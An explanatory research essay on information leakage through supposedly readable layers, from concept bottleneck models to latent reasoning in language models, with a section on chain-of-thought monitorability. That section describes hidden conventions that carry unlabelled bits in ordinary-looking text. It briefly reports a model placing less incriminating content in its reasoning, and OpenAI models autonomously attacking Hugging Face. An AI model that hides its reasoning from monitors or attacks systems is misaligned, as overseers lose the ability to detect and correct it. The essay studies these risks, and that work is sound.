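# Do readable bottlenecks on latent reasoning stay readable under optimization?

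## Readable bottlenecks and the ways information can get past them

Some AI systems contain a layer that their designers want people to read. In an X-ray classifier, it might hold scores for "bone spur" and "narrow joint space". In a language model, it might hold a weighted mixture of words, a code from a fixed list, or a passage of text. Such a layer is a legibility bottleneck if the designers also intend all later computation to depend on it. Someone reading the layer should then see what the system's answer is based on, even though nobody can interpret the network's other numbers.

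Training adjusts the network toward whatever improves its task score, and the encoding that scores best may not match the labels on the layer. Researchers have documented this mismatch in image classifiers since 2021. This risk now matters for language models too, because some of them do part of their reasoning in internal vectors, and several designs pass that reasoning through a readable layer in an attempt to keep it open to inspection.

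### Concept bottleneck models

The best-studied example is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), a network that first predicts named human concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions. Versions for recognising faces and animals go back to 2009. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general method for deep networks.

A CBM joins two functions. The first, g, maps an input x (say, the pixels of an X-ray) to k concept scores, and the second, f, maps those scores to an answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Because f never receives the image, any information it uses has to pass through the k scores. Koh and colleagues graded knee arthritis using ten clinical concepts and identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes such as wing colour. A person can also overwrite a score by hand, which is called an intervention. For example, a radiologist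 who realises that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct the score, and f then recomputes the grade.

The two functions can learn in three ways:

- Independent training: g learns to predict concepts from images, and f learns to predict answers from the true concepts that human annotators supplied. The two meet only at test time.
- Sequential training: g learns as before, and f then learns from g's predicted scores.
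- Joint training: g and f learn together, minimising the sum over all training examples of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

In the joint loss, L_Y measures the error in the answer y, L_C measures the error in each concept cⱼ, and λ sets the weight given to the concept errors. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network trained only to predict the answer, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential version.

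Only joint training passes the error in the answer back through the concept scores to change g. On the bird task, Koh and colleagues report error rates of 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 19.9% for the joint model, compared with 17.5% for a standard network with no concept training. (On the X-rays, the sequential and joint models tied, and both slightly beat the standard network.) The joint model's concept predictions for birds were also slightly better, with 3.1% wrong instead of 3.4%, which may explain some of its improvement. Information about bird species hidden in the exact scores could also explain some of it, and we can't separate the two effects using accuracy figures.

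Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, supported this second explanation. They argued that a joint model learns information useful for predicting the answer beyond what it needs to get the concept right, whereas independent and sequential training give g no incentive to do so. Even with sequential training, the scores can still carry by-products of the image, and f can learn to use them.

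### Leakage, and why it needs no intent

What makes this possible is the difference between a soft value, a graded score such as a probability of 0.03, and a hard value, the same score rounded to yes or no. Leakage is information that passes through a bottleneck and affects the answer but is not contained in the readable labels. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it as the information that soft concepts give about the answer once the hard concepts are known:

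I(y; c_soft | c_hard) = H(y | c_hard) − H(y | c_soft, c_hard)

Here H(y | c_hard) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains for someone who knows only the yes-or-no labels. The other term is the same quantity for someone who also knows the exact scores.

Even a small difference in scores can leak information, as a constructed example shows. Suppose a CBM with a single concept, bone spur, has to choose between two equally common answers, A and B, for patients without bone spurs. If g outputs 0.01 for every A patient and 0.03 for every B patient, both scores round to "no", so the label doesn't help f choose between A and B. But f can separate them by putting a threshold at 0.02, so the scores leak one bit. A check of concept accuracy would not detect this leak, because every concept prediction is correct.

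Joint training favours this arrangement. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, moving half the patients from 0.01 to 0.03 adds about 0.01 to the average concept loss, while telling A from B can cut the answer loss from 0.69 to nearly zero. In this example, the change would lower the total loss for any concept-loss weight λ below about 68, and Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the birds. An even larger λ would not be enough to rule this out, because scores of 0.001 and 0.003 carry the same bit and add only a tenth as much to the concept loss. f could distinguish these scores about as easily, since the joint classifiers of Koh and colleagues pass scores to f on a log-odds scale, where the gap hardly shrinks.

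Each training step adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, which pushes the network toward any encoding that improves the score, readable or not. This optimization pressure is enough to keep a bottleneck from staying readable, in two different ways, even if the model doesn't want to hide anything.

The example depends on an incomplete concept set, one that lacks something needed to predict the answer. If the labels already determined the answer, H(y | c_hard) would be zero, and by this measure nothing could leak. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that concept sets are seldom complete in practice, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Espinosa Zarlenga also separates leakage about the answer from leakage between concepts, where the score for one concept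 carries extra information about another. The formula above measures only leakage about the answer. Outside toy examples, researchers have to estimate either kind of leakage, because real concept representations are usually continuous and often have many dimensions.

### Latent reasoning and the wish to read it

The same problem arises in language models, in a less tidy setting. These models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a hard problem, a model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, which become part of its input. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, describes how the model computes a hidden state (a single long vector) at each position in the text, converts it into probabilities over the vocabulary, and commits to one token. If the vector also represented a near-tie between two possible next steps,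 the written token does not show it.

Latent reasoning is intermediate reasoning that stays in the model's internal vectors. Coconut, a method from 2024, does this most directly by feeding the hidden state back in as the next input instead of producing a word. An ordinary model also computes a good deal between written tokens, but its number of layers limits how many unwritten steps it can run in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) introduces a measure of the length of this unwritten chain. Feeding vectors back in lifts the limit set by the layers.

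Such designs have moved beyond small experiments. Google DeepMind has released DiffusionGemma, a model that refines a whole block of text over repeated steps. It passes mixtures of word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) between steps, alongside ordinary tokens (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*). Press reports in September 2026 said that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more computation before it has to write anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, interprets this as a sign that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

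The alarm came from people who use written reasoning for oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, argues that models that think in human language give overseers a chance to look for the intent to misbehave, but warns that this opportunity may be fragile. After several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

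Written reasoning is an imperfect standard for judging latent reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make models monitorable, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Still, written reasoning is at least in a language that people know. A readable layer inside latent reasoning is an attempt to keep that advantage while still letting the model reason in vectors.

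### How much a single step can hold

Upper limits on storage give a rough idea of how much could go unread. The figures below are for one reasoning step.

| What passes to the next step | Where the limit comes from | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One token from a vocabulary of 128,256 | log₂ 128,256 | about 17 bits |
| A mixture of ten such tokens with 8-bit weights | ten tokens at 17 bits each, plus nine free weights at 8 bits | roughly 240 bits |
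| A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each | 2,048 × 16 | 32,768 bits |

(The tenth weight follows from the other nine, because the weights sum to one. Since a mixture has no order, the strict limit is some 22 bits lower.)

On these assumptions, a vector can hold about 1,900 times as much information as a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives a ratio of about 2,700 for a somewhat wider vector and a smaller vocabulary. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, point out that real text carries much less information than its tokens could, because grammar and meaning rule out most token sequences. For vectors, they count only the bits in each number that survive noise, which can be far fewer than sixteen.

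These are storage limits, and a model may use very little of its capacity. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small and old language model, a series of latent steps for school mathematics problems and trained it only on the final answers. In this one model, the latent steps did not improve accuracy over a version with no reasoning steps, but the latent vectors still drifted during training away from the region where the embeddings of written reasoning lie.

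A low limit is not much comfort either. The leak in the bone-spur example was a single bit, and it decided every answer.

### Three routes past the labels

How information gets past a readable layer depends on what the layer holds.

- Graded values carry information in the exact size of a score or weight. The bone-spur model works this way. So would a language model that passed on a mixture of the same two words at 60/40 in one case and 61/39 in another, if later steps treated the two differently.
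- Off-vocabulary directions are changes in an internal vector that do not show in the tokens an overseer reads from it. A common way to read a vector is vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, which lists the tokens that the vector scores highest through the model's output layer. Two vectors can give the same short list and still differ in ways that later layers use.
- Private conventions can arise among discrete symbols, where there are no graded values left to exploit. Imagine a model that writes "therefore" when a running total is even and "so" when it is odd. The text reads normally and each word carries one unlabelled bit.

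Training does not put equal pressure on all three. Scores, weights and vectors are continuous, so the error in the answer can flow back through them and adjust them by tiny amounts. Choosing a token normally blocks this. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) consider this difference important because they worry that sending the error signal back through a layer changes its contents in ways that match no human meaning. They expect this much less from reinforcement learning on written tokens, which mostly searches among outputs close to what the model learned from human text.

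That argument is about likelihood, so it doesn't rule out private conventions. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of hidden reasoning inside GPT-6 Astra's ordinary-looking text. It is less clear what to expect from latent designs. Engels and colleagues judge DiffusionGemma to be about as monitorable as the comparable ordinary model, but they caution that a large amount of reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the latent states of future models much more opaque.

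### Bottlenecks and readouts

A readable description of a model's internal state is a bottleneck only if the model's later computation depends on it. A decoder that describes the state without this dependence is a readout. Koh and colleagues give the simplest case, a network that predicts concepts and the answer side by side from the same input. It had the lowest error of any model in their bird comparison, 16.2%, but editing one of its concept predictions doesn't change the answer, because the answer isn't computed from them.

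Some models fall in between, passing f both concept scores and a set of unlabelled features. Designers usually add these features because the concept set is incomplete and accuracy suffers without them. Editing a concept can still change the answer, but f also receives information that the labels don't cover.

Training on the task alone creates no pressure to distort a readout, because no information that affects the score passes through it. For the same reason, a readout can be wrong or leave out something important without making the model perform any worse. A bottleneck has to carry the information the answer needs, so its contents deserve attention, but training also puts pressure on them.

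An intervention can distinguish the two if it includes edits that leave the label unchanged. Overwriting a value in a pure readout changes nothing downstream. In the bone-spur model, replacing 0.03 with 0.01 changes the output from B to A while the label stays at "no", so f depends on something in the layer that the label does not show.

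## Soft concept scores in image classifiers

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al.) tested two natural expectations about concept scores. A score should depend on the part of the image that shows its concept, and it should predict the answer no better than the concept's true value does. Both failed on the bird and knee X-ray tasks, but for different reasons, and only the second failure is very informative about leakage.

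### Accurate scores that depend on the wrong pixels

Margeloiu and colleagues tested the first expectation with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. They made the maps for training images on which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods they tried.

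They found this in joint and independent models alike, so joint training can't be the cause. The labels are a more likely cause. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, whether or not the photograph showed them. A network can then learn to predict leg colour from anything else that identifies the species.

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on pictures of three playing cards, treating each card as a concept. When the hands varied from image to image, most concept scores drew 70–80% of their positive relevance from the right card. When the pictures showed only six fixed hands, so that the two and four of hearts always appeared together, most relevance maps no longer picked out the right card. Image-by-image labels helped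 less consistently on chest X-rays, where even the best concepts had just under 40% of their relevance inside the regions radiologists had outlined.

Depending on the right pixels doesn't guarantee that a score carries only its label, though. In the six-hand version, the four of clubs was one of the few concepts with a sensible saliency map, yet Furby and colleagues could use its score to predict whether the six and nine of diamonds were present. (Margeloiu and colleagues themselves doubted that existing saliency methods suit concept bottlenecks.)

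Their test of the second expectation is more informative. They trained knee X-ray models with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared them with an "oracle", a network that received the true value of that concept. For the tenth concept, the oracle's typical error was 0.80 on an arthritis scale running from 0 to 3. The independent model's error was 0.79, the sequential model's 0.75 and the joint model's 0.44. With all ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42, so it predicted almost as well from one score as from ten. Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training and suggested that independent training might be the only safe option.

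They read the sequential results as roughly matching the oracle, but the sequential model beat it on nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and tied on the other. A predicted concept contains mistakes, so it should do worse than the true value unless the score carries extra information. Some of the gain may have come from the network averaging out one reader's errors, since most of the "true" values came from a single radiologist. Still, the results were an early sign that leakage persists without joint training.

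### Parity from "is a 4" and "is a 5"

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, made the point with an experiment whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. They took MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images, and removed every four and five, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained a concept network g, with two hidden layers of 128 units, to output two scores, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct labels were "no" and "no" for every image, so they contained no information about parity. They then froze g and trained a second network f, of the same size, to predict from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even.

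On test images, f reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In the leakage formula, the hard labels leave the full one bit of uncertainty about parity. An accuracy of 69% means that the scores remove at least 0.11 bits of it, by Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain at a given error rate. All of that is leakage, even though g was never trained on the error in the parity predictions.

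This happens because a soft score depends on how far an image is from a concept's decision surface, while a yes-or-no label depends only on which side the image is on. The last layer of g computes the concept's log-odds as w · h + b, where h is a vector of features that the earlier layers compute from the image. The decision surface is the set of points where this sum is zero and the score is 0.5. Dividing the log-odds by the length of w gives the signed distance from h to that surface. Two concepts give two distances, which work as rough coordinates for the image, and f can learn which regions contain odd digits.

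Mahinpei and colleagues checked this against the first principal component of the images, the single direction along which they vary most. An image's position along that direction had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" score and −0.67 with the "is a 5" score. The scores had therefore retained approximate information about this position, which by itself happens to predict whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

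In this set-up, g had no positive examples, so it had no real boundary between fours and other digits to learn. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) avoided this problem in *GlanceNets*. They trained the two concept scores on fours and fives only, then tested whether a linear classifier could use them to predict the parity of the other digits. Its accuracy was about 64%, so the effect also appears with a different protocol and a simpler classifier.

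Marconato and colleagues interpret this kind of leakage as a problem of unfamiliar inputs, because g has to score digits unlike any it was trained on. They argue that more labelled fours and fives would not help, because a better representation of those digits may convey even more about the rest. Their own model rejects unfamiliar images, including about 85% of the test digits. When a random guess replaced each rejected answer, its accuracy fell to about 51%. Rejection works when the missing factor is absent from the training data, but if the factor also varies during training, test images don't look unfamiliar.

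The same kind of leakage also appears when the concepts are relevant and every concept has examples. Mahinpei and colleagues built a data set of points in a plane, divided into three groups that served as concepts, with a task boundary that cut across the groups. A network that received the true group was 74.5% accurate. With sequentially trained concept scores, accuracy rose to 95.9%, close to the 99.3% a network reached from the raw coordinates. When they plotted the scores, they got a slightly bent copy of the original plane. Squeezing each score into the range from 0 to 1 bent the copy further, and accuracy dropped to 89.5%.

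So a routine choice of output function changed how useful the "concepts" appeared to be, even with the same concepts and task. A model's accuracy can therefore mislead anyone who treats it as evidence about the world. In an example from Mahinpei and colleagues, a score for increased tremors could predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors and Parkinson's were only weakly related in the data.

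### A missing concept under joint training

In the parity experiment, training did not reward g for helping f. Mahinpei and colleagues also trained the two networks jointly and left out a concept that the answer needs, so that training strongly rewarded g for helping f.

They drew three independent random numbers, x, y and z, and defined three concepts, one for whether each number is positive. The answer is "yes" if at least two of the numbers are positive. The network received seven inputs computed from the numbers, such as x + sin x, which were enough to determine all three signs. The model of most interest had only two units in its bottleneck, supervised on the signs of x and y.

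If those two units carried only their labels, they would settle the answer only when x and y have the same sign, which is half the time. Otherwise the answer depends on z, and the model could do no better than chance. Its accuracy would be at most 75% and its AUC at most 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A network trained on the true signs of x and y reached exactly these figures. The jointly trained model reached an AUC of 0.999, which is only possible if its two units also carried the sign of z.

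To find the extra information, Mahinpei and colleagues tried to predict each concept from each unit alone. They did the same for a model with all three concepts supervised, and for one with two supervised units and a third, free unit with no label. The three concepts are independent, so a unit that carries only its own concept should predict the others with an AUC of about 0.5. The table gives the AUCs for the supervised units.

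| Bottleneck | Own concept | Other supervised concepts | Missing concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three supervised units | above 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.67 | none missing |
| Two supervised units | 0.97 and 0.98 | 0.64 and 0.66 | 0.75 and 0.74 |
| Two supervised units and one free unit | above 0.999 | 0.59 and 0.60 | 0.68 and 0.69 |

We find no problem with the two-unit model if we check only whether each unit predicts its own concept. The units also leaked information about one another even when no concept was missing. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this leakage can correct errors, because f can make up for one poor concept score with information stored in the others.

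These results hold at a concept-loss weight λ of 0.1. The two-unit model's AUC stayed above 0.98 at every weight Mahinpei and colleagues tried up to that value, but large weights reduced the model's accuracy considerably. They did not train a sequential model on this task, so we can't tell how much of the leakage joint training added. I expect it added most of it, because z is independent of the other two numbers and is of little use to a network trained only to find the sign of x.

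### Why free units and decorrelation did not help

The free unit in the last row of the table was an attempted remedy. If the answer needs information that the labels don't cover, an unlabelled unit might encode it, so that the supervised units encode only their own concepts. Over repeated runs, this unit predicted the missing concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that it did not reliably correspond to that concept.

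That number is hard to interpret because an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, since reversing the sign of the score recovers the concept. The wide spread suggests that the free unit often did carry the sign of z, but in a direction that varied from run to run. The better evidence against the remedy is that the supervised units still predicted z at 0.68 and 0.69, only a little below the 0.75 they reached without the free unit. The joint loss does not reward putting the missing information in one place, because any division of it among the three units that gives f the information it needs lowers the answer loss equally well.

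Another remedy is to force the units apart. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, proposed a layer that does this inside an ordinary image network. It transforms the activations z into

Qᵀ W (z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ and QᵀQ = I

where μ is the mean of the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by W gives every channel the same variance and removes all correlation between channels. Rotating by Q preserves both properties, so training can choose the rotation that gives example images of each concept their highest activations on that concept's channel.

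Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening on the digits 1 to 6, with the task of deciding whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned one channel with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left "is a 3" out. Most runs aligned only one of the two concepts well, so they reported a run that aligned both and passed the purity checks from the original paper. Even there, a small network that received any single channel could identify any of the three digits with over 95% accuracy. (Always answering "no" would score about 83%.)

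The purity checks missed this for two reasons. First, zero correlation is much weaker than independence. If u is spread evenly around zero, u and u² are uncorrelated, although u determines u². The second reason is specific to image networks, where each channel is a grid of activations covering the picture. Chen, Bei and Rudin aligned and checked each channel using a single number that summarises the grid, but later layers can receive the whole grid, which may still show the shape of the digit.

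The experiment does not show that the classifier used all of this information. In this network, the layers after the whitening layer averaged each channel before the final weighting, which discarded much of what the test network could read. The interpretation was still flawed, because the final weights were 0.874 for the "is a 1" channel and 0.056 for the "is a 2" channel, although the two concepts matter equally for the task. If the whitening layer came earlier in a network, later layers could use the full grid.

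Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, reached a similar conclusion about whitening in an independent comparison. They compared how well each learned concept predicts the other concepts with how well its true label does. By this measure, whitened channels were at least as impure as representations learned without concept labels, and keeping the full grid made them worse. The measure is rough, since Parisini and colleagues found that it gives clearly positive values even for independently trained models with yes-or-no concepts, which by construction have no leakage.

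### Leakage with and without pressure from the answer

The experiments suggest that leakage has two sources. A soft score preserves some of the layout of the data whatever the task, and a later network can exploit this if it happens to be useful. Joint training adds to the leakage by using the error in the answer to adjust the scores until they are useful. The single-concept X-ray models allow the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how they were trained. On the tenth concept, sequential training lowered the error by 0.05 compared with the oracle, and joint training lowered it by 0.36.

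Parisini and colleagues say that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones, citing Mahinpei and colleagues. I don't think the evidence supports this as a general claim. Mahinpei and colleagues used sequential training for some tasks and joint training for others, and the X-ray results show a large gap between the two. Mahinpei and colleagues did show that sequential training doesn't always prevent leakage.

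Raising the weight on the concept loss doesn't eliminate leakage. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage as how much more information the scores carried, about the answer and about each other, than the true concepts did. In jointly trained models, leakage fell as the weight rose but levelled off above zero, and very large weights hurt accuracy or made leakage rise again. Removing concepts that the answer needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

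Accuracy is a poor guide to whether concept scores stay readable. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models on images of simple 3D shapes, with concept-loss weights of 0.1 and 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, accuracy stayed the same in the model with the 0.1 weight but fell by 67 percentage points in the other. Koh and colleagues had earlier found that the error of a knee X-ray model with a low concept weight increased slightly when they corrected its concepts.

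Leaked information can also make a model fail on new data. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a joint model on simple shapes whose background colour usually matched the answer. On images without the coloured backgrounds, the model still predicted the concepts accurately but predicted the answers poorly, even though the concepts fully determined them. The scores had probably carried the background colour too. The leakage formula would give zero here, because the true concepts leave no uncertainty about the answer for the scores to remove. The formula measures what the scores could add, so it can miss extra information that f uses.

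Mahinpei and colleagues ran small experiments. The network for the three-number task had layers of 8, 6, 4 and 1 units and 2,000 training examples. MNIST is unusually simple, and one direction in the data is nearly enough to tell odd digits from even ones. Small networks may exaggerate the problem. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues shrank a joint model's concept network, its concepts became less accurate and less pure. But Parisini and colleagues found leakage with much larger standard image networks, on bird photographs and on medical images of skin lesions. The 69% figure depends on the data set and the network, so there is little reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

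## Hard concepts: what rounding removes and what it leaves

Rounding is the simplest remedy for a score that carries too much information. A hard concept bottleneck passes f only a yes or a no for each concept. In the bone-spur model, rounding removes the bit that separated answer A from answer B.

By the leakage formula, such a layer can't leak. If the soft and hard values are identical, the scores add nothing to the labels, whatever the network does. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) compares the predicted concepts with the true ones instead of with their own rounded values. Under this definition, a hard layer leaks if its mistakes help f predict the answer.

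Training determines whether the networks develop a private code. The standard hard concept bottleneck model (CBM) trains its two networks independently, so neither is rewarded for using one. Some newer models use yes-or-no concepts but train both networks jointly, which gives weaker protection against a private code.

### Back to chance when the labels are uninformative

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested rounding on tasks where they knew how much the labels could contribute. Their f was a nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a vote among the three training examples with the most similar concept values. The rule needs no training, so a badly trained f could not hide a leak.

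| Task | Soft scores | Hard labels | Hard labels averaged over dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, concept unrelated to the answer | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Odd or even digits, no 3s or 4s in the data | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Odd or even digits, all ten digits | 64.2% | 59.6% | 59.8% |
| Clusters, concept impossible to determine for one answer | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |

The second row is a version of the parity experiment with "is a 3" and "is a 4" as the concepts, and rounding brings accuracy back to chance. The third row provides a check using data that include all ten digits. The two labels determine the parity of the 3s and 4s, but the model can only guess for the other eight digits, four odd and four even. Accuracy should therefore be about 60%, and the hard model reached 59.6%.

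These results confirm that rounding removes the information in the exact scores. This outcome was almost certain in advance, because no classifier can beat chance using one or two accurate labels that are unrelated to the answer. The results don't show how much information a hundred labels could carry, or what would happen if g were also trained on the error in the answer.

In the last row of the table, the clusters for "concept present" and "concept absent" overlap for one of the two answers, so g's prediction should be uncertain. That uncertainty is a good clue to the answer, but rounding discards it. To keep it, Lockhart and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout normally switches off random units of a network only during training, but they left it on at prediction time, ran each input through g repeatedly, rounded each output to yes or no, and averaged the results. For a point far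 from the decision surface, nearly all the rounded outputs should be the same, however far away it is, so the average no longer works as a coordinate. Near the surface, the rounded outputs are mixed, and f receives a graded value that reflects the uncertainty.

By the leakage formula, the rise from 51.9% to 95.2% still counts as leakage, because the averaged vote contains information about the answer that the rounded label lacks. Lockhart and colleagues count it as legitimate, which seems reasonable, since a reader who sees a score of 0.5 would correctly conclude that the model is unsure. The order of the steps matters, because averaging the scores without rounding them first still gave 83.7% accuracy on the unrelated-concept clusters. Their method also recovers only some of the useful uncertainty. On another task, with slightly overlapping clusters, it reached 59.5%, compared with 99.5%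 for soft scores.

### Recovering accuracy without soft scores

Hard models are often less accurate than soft ones. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) attribute this gap to an incomplete concept set and a concept network that predicts each concept separately.

To see why separate predictions hurt, suppose an image leaves g undecided between fur and scales, with a probability of 0.5 for each. If g draws the two concepts independently, a quarter of the draws give an animal with both and another quarter an animal with neither. The f of a soft model can learn what two scores of 0.5 mean, but the f of a hard model just receives an impossible animal. Havasi and colleagues therefore made the concept network autoregressive, so that it predicts each concept from the image and the concepts already drawn:

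p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

Once the network has sampled "fur", it can make "scales" very unlikely. The table gives the results on the bird photographs, where the concepts determine the species.

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
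| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Havasi and colleagues blame leakage for the soft models' poor concept accuracy. The third row is striking, but getting every concept right is a strict standard. A model that got 3% of its concepts wrong, with the errors spread evenly, would get them all right on only about 3% of images.

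Leakage can't explain the gap between the first and fourth rows, because the two models' concept networks have the same training objective and neither learns from the answer. The gap more likely comes from training length, since the hard model trained for 150 passes over the data and the soft one for 60. When both trained for 20 passes on hospital records, they tied at 38.7%. Interventions give better evidence against the soft models. When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the sequential and joint soft models became less accurate, while the independent and hard models improved.

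The autoregressive model's two scores are almost equal, so it rarely gets the species right with even one concept wrong. It seems to produce a whole species profile at once, either the right one or a wrong one. The labels are then accurate, but they don't show that the network detected each feature separately. Rounding doesn't affect this problem, which also appeared in the saliency maps.

These hard models also draw 200 sets of yes-or-no concepts from the predicted probabilities, rather than simply rounding them, and average the 200 resulting predictions. Changing a probability from 0.01 to 0.03 gives about six yeses instead of two, so a little graded information still gets through. The change moves the average prediction by at most two percentage points, which matters only when the answers are nearly tied. f hasn't been trained in a way that would teach it to exploit this, though joint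 training could teach it.

Havasi and colleagues supplemented incomplete concept sets with a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no units, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. The side channel resembles the free unit that failed to keep the labelled units clean in the three-number experiment, but here f receives the true concepts while the side channel trains, so the error in the answer has no direct path back through the labelled units. When they withheld some of the concepts, the side channel brought accuracy up to that of a joint soft model. On the hospital records, interventions worked as well as with the full concept set, and on the birds they worked nearly as well unless very few groups of concepts were available.

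A small extra network can estimate the side channel's contents from the concepts alone, which lets a user switch the channel off. Comparing predictions with and without it gives a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

This score is the share of the available information about the answer that the labelled concepts contain. A score well below 1 indicates that the labels explain only part of the decision and the rest remains unreadable, although its location is known.

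### Random concepts that predict the answer

Mahinpei and colleagues questioned whether rounding is enough when there are many concepts. They labelled images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with meaningless concepts. Each concept was a random plane through the space of pixel values, and an image got a "yes" if it fell on one side. They trained networks to predict whether the digit was even from either the yes-or-no labels or the soft scores of a network trained to predict those labels.

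| Random concepts | Hard labels | Soft scores | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A similar network that received all 784 pixels reached 99%. Rounding therefore removed a lot of information, and removed more as the number of concepts grew. But a hundred meaningless yes-or-no labels still predicted parity 28 points better than guessing.

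The way Mahinpei and colleagues drew the planes probably explains much of this. They gave every pixel a random weight between 0 and 1. Because no weight is negative, the weighted sum mostly measures how much ink the digit has. Each concept then amounts to "less ink than some threshold", and several thresholds together measure the ink roughly. Zeros and sixes usually take more ink than ones and sevens, so ink happens to predict parity in this data set. This would also explain why the hard column stops improving at about 78%, since more thresholds on the same quantity add little.

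This isn't leakage under either definition if the networks in the hard column received the true labels, as the description suggests. A reader who saw all the labels would have all the information f had, but couldn't tell from names such as "concept 37" that the labels jointly measure ink. The same could happen with meaningful names if a long list of irrelevant concepts jointly identified the answer.

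Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to prevent this by limiting which concepts can count towards which answer. GPT-4 wrote the concepts for their model, SupCBM, by listing five visible parts for each class, such as a beak, and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed". A fixed table records which concepts belong to which class, and the score for a class is the sum of its concepts' probabilities, so there is no trained f that could learn an unexpected use for an irrelevant concept. During training, each image is labelled only with concepts from its own class, and only with the two descriptions of each part that match the image best.

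Sun and colleagues measured leakage by removing the most important concepts from trained models and recording how fast accuracy fell. They reasoned that accuracy should fall quickly if a model depends on its concepts, but more slowly if it is leaky and can get the same information elsewhere. A control model with random "concepts" still had about 90% accuracy on a set of flower photographs after losing the most important tenth of them. SupCBM's accuracy fell fastest of all the models tested.

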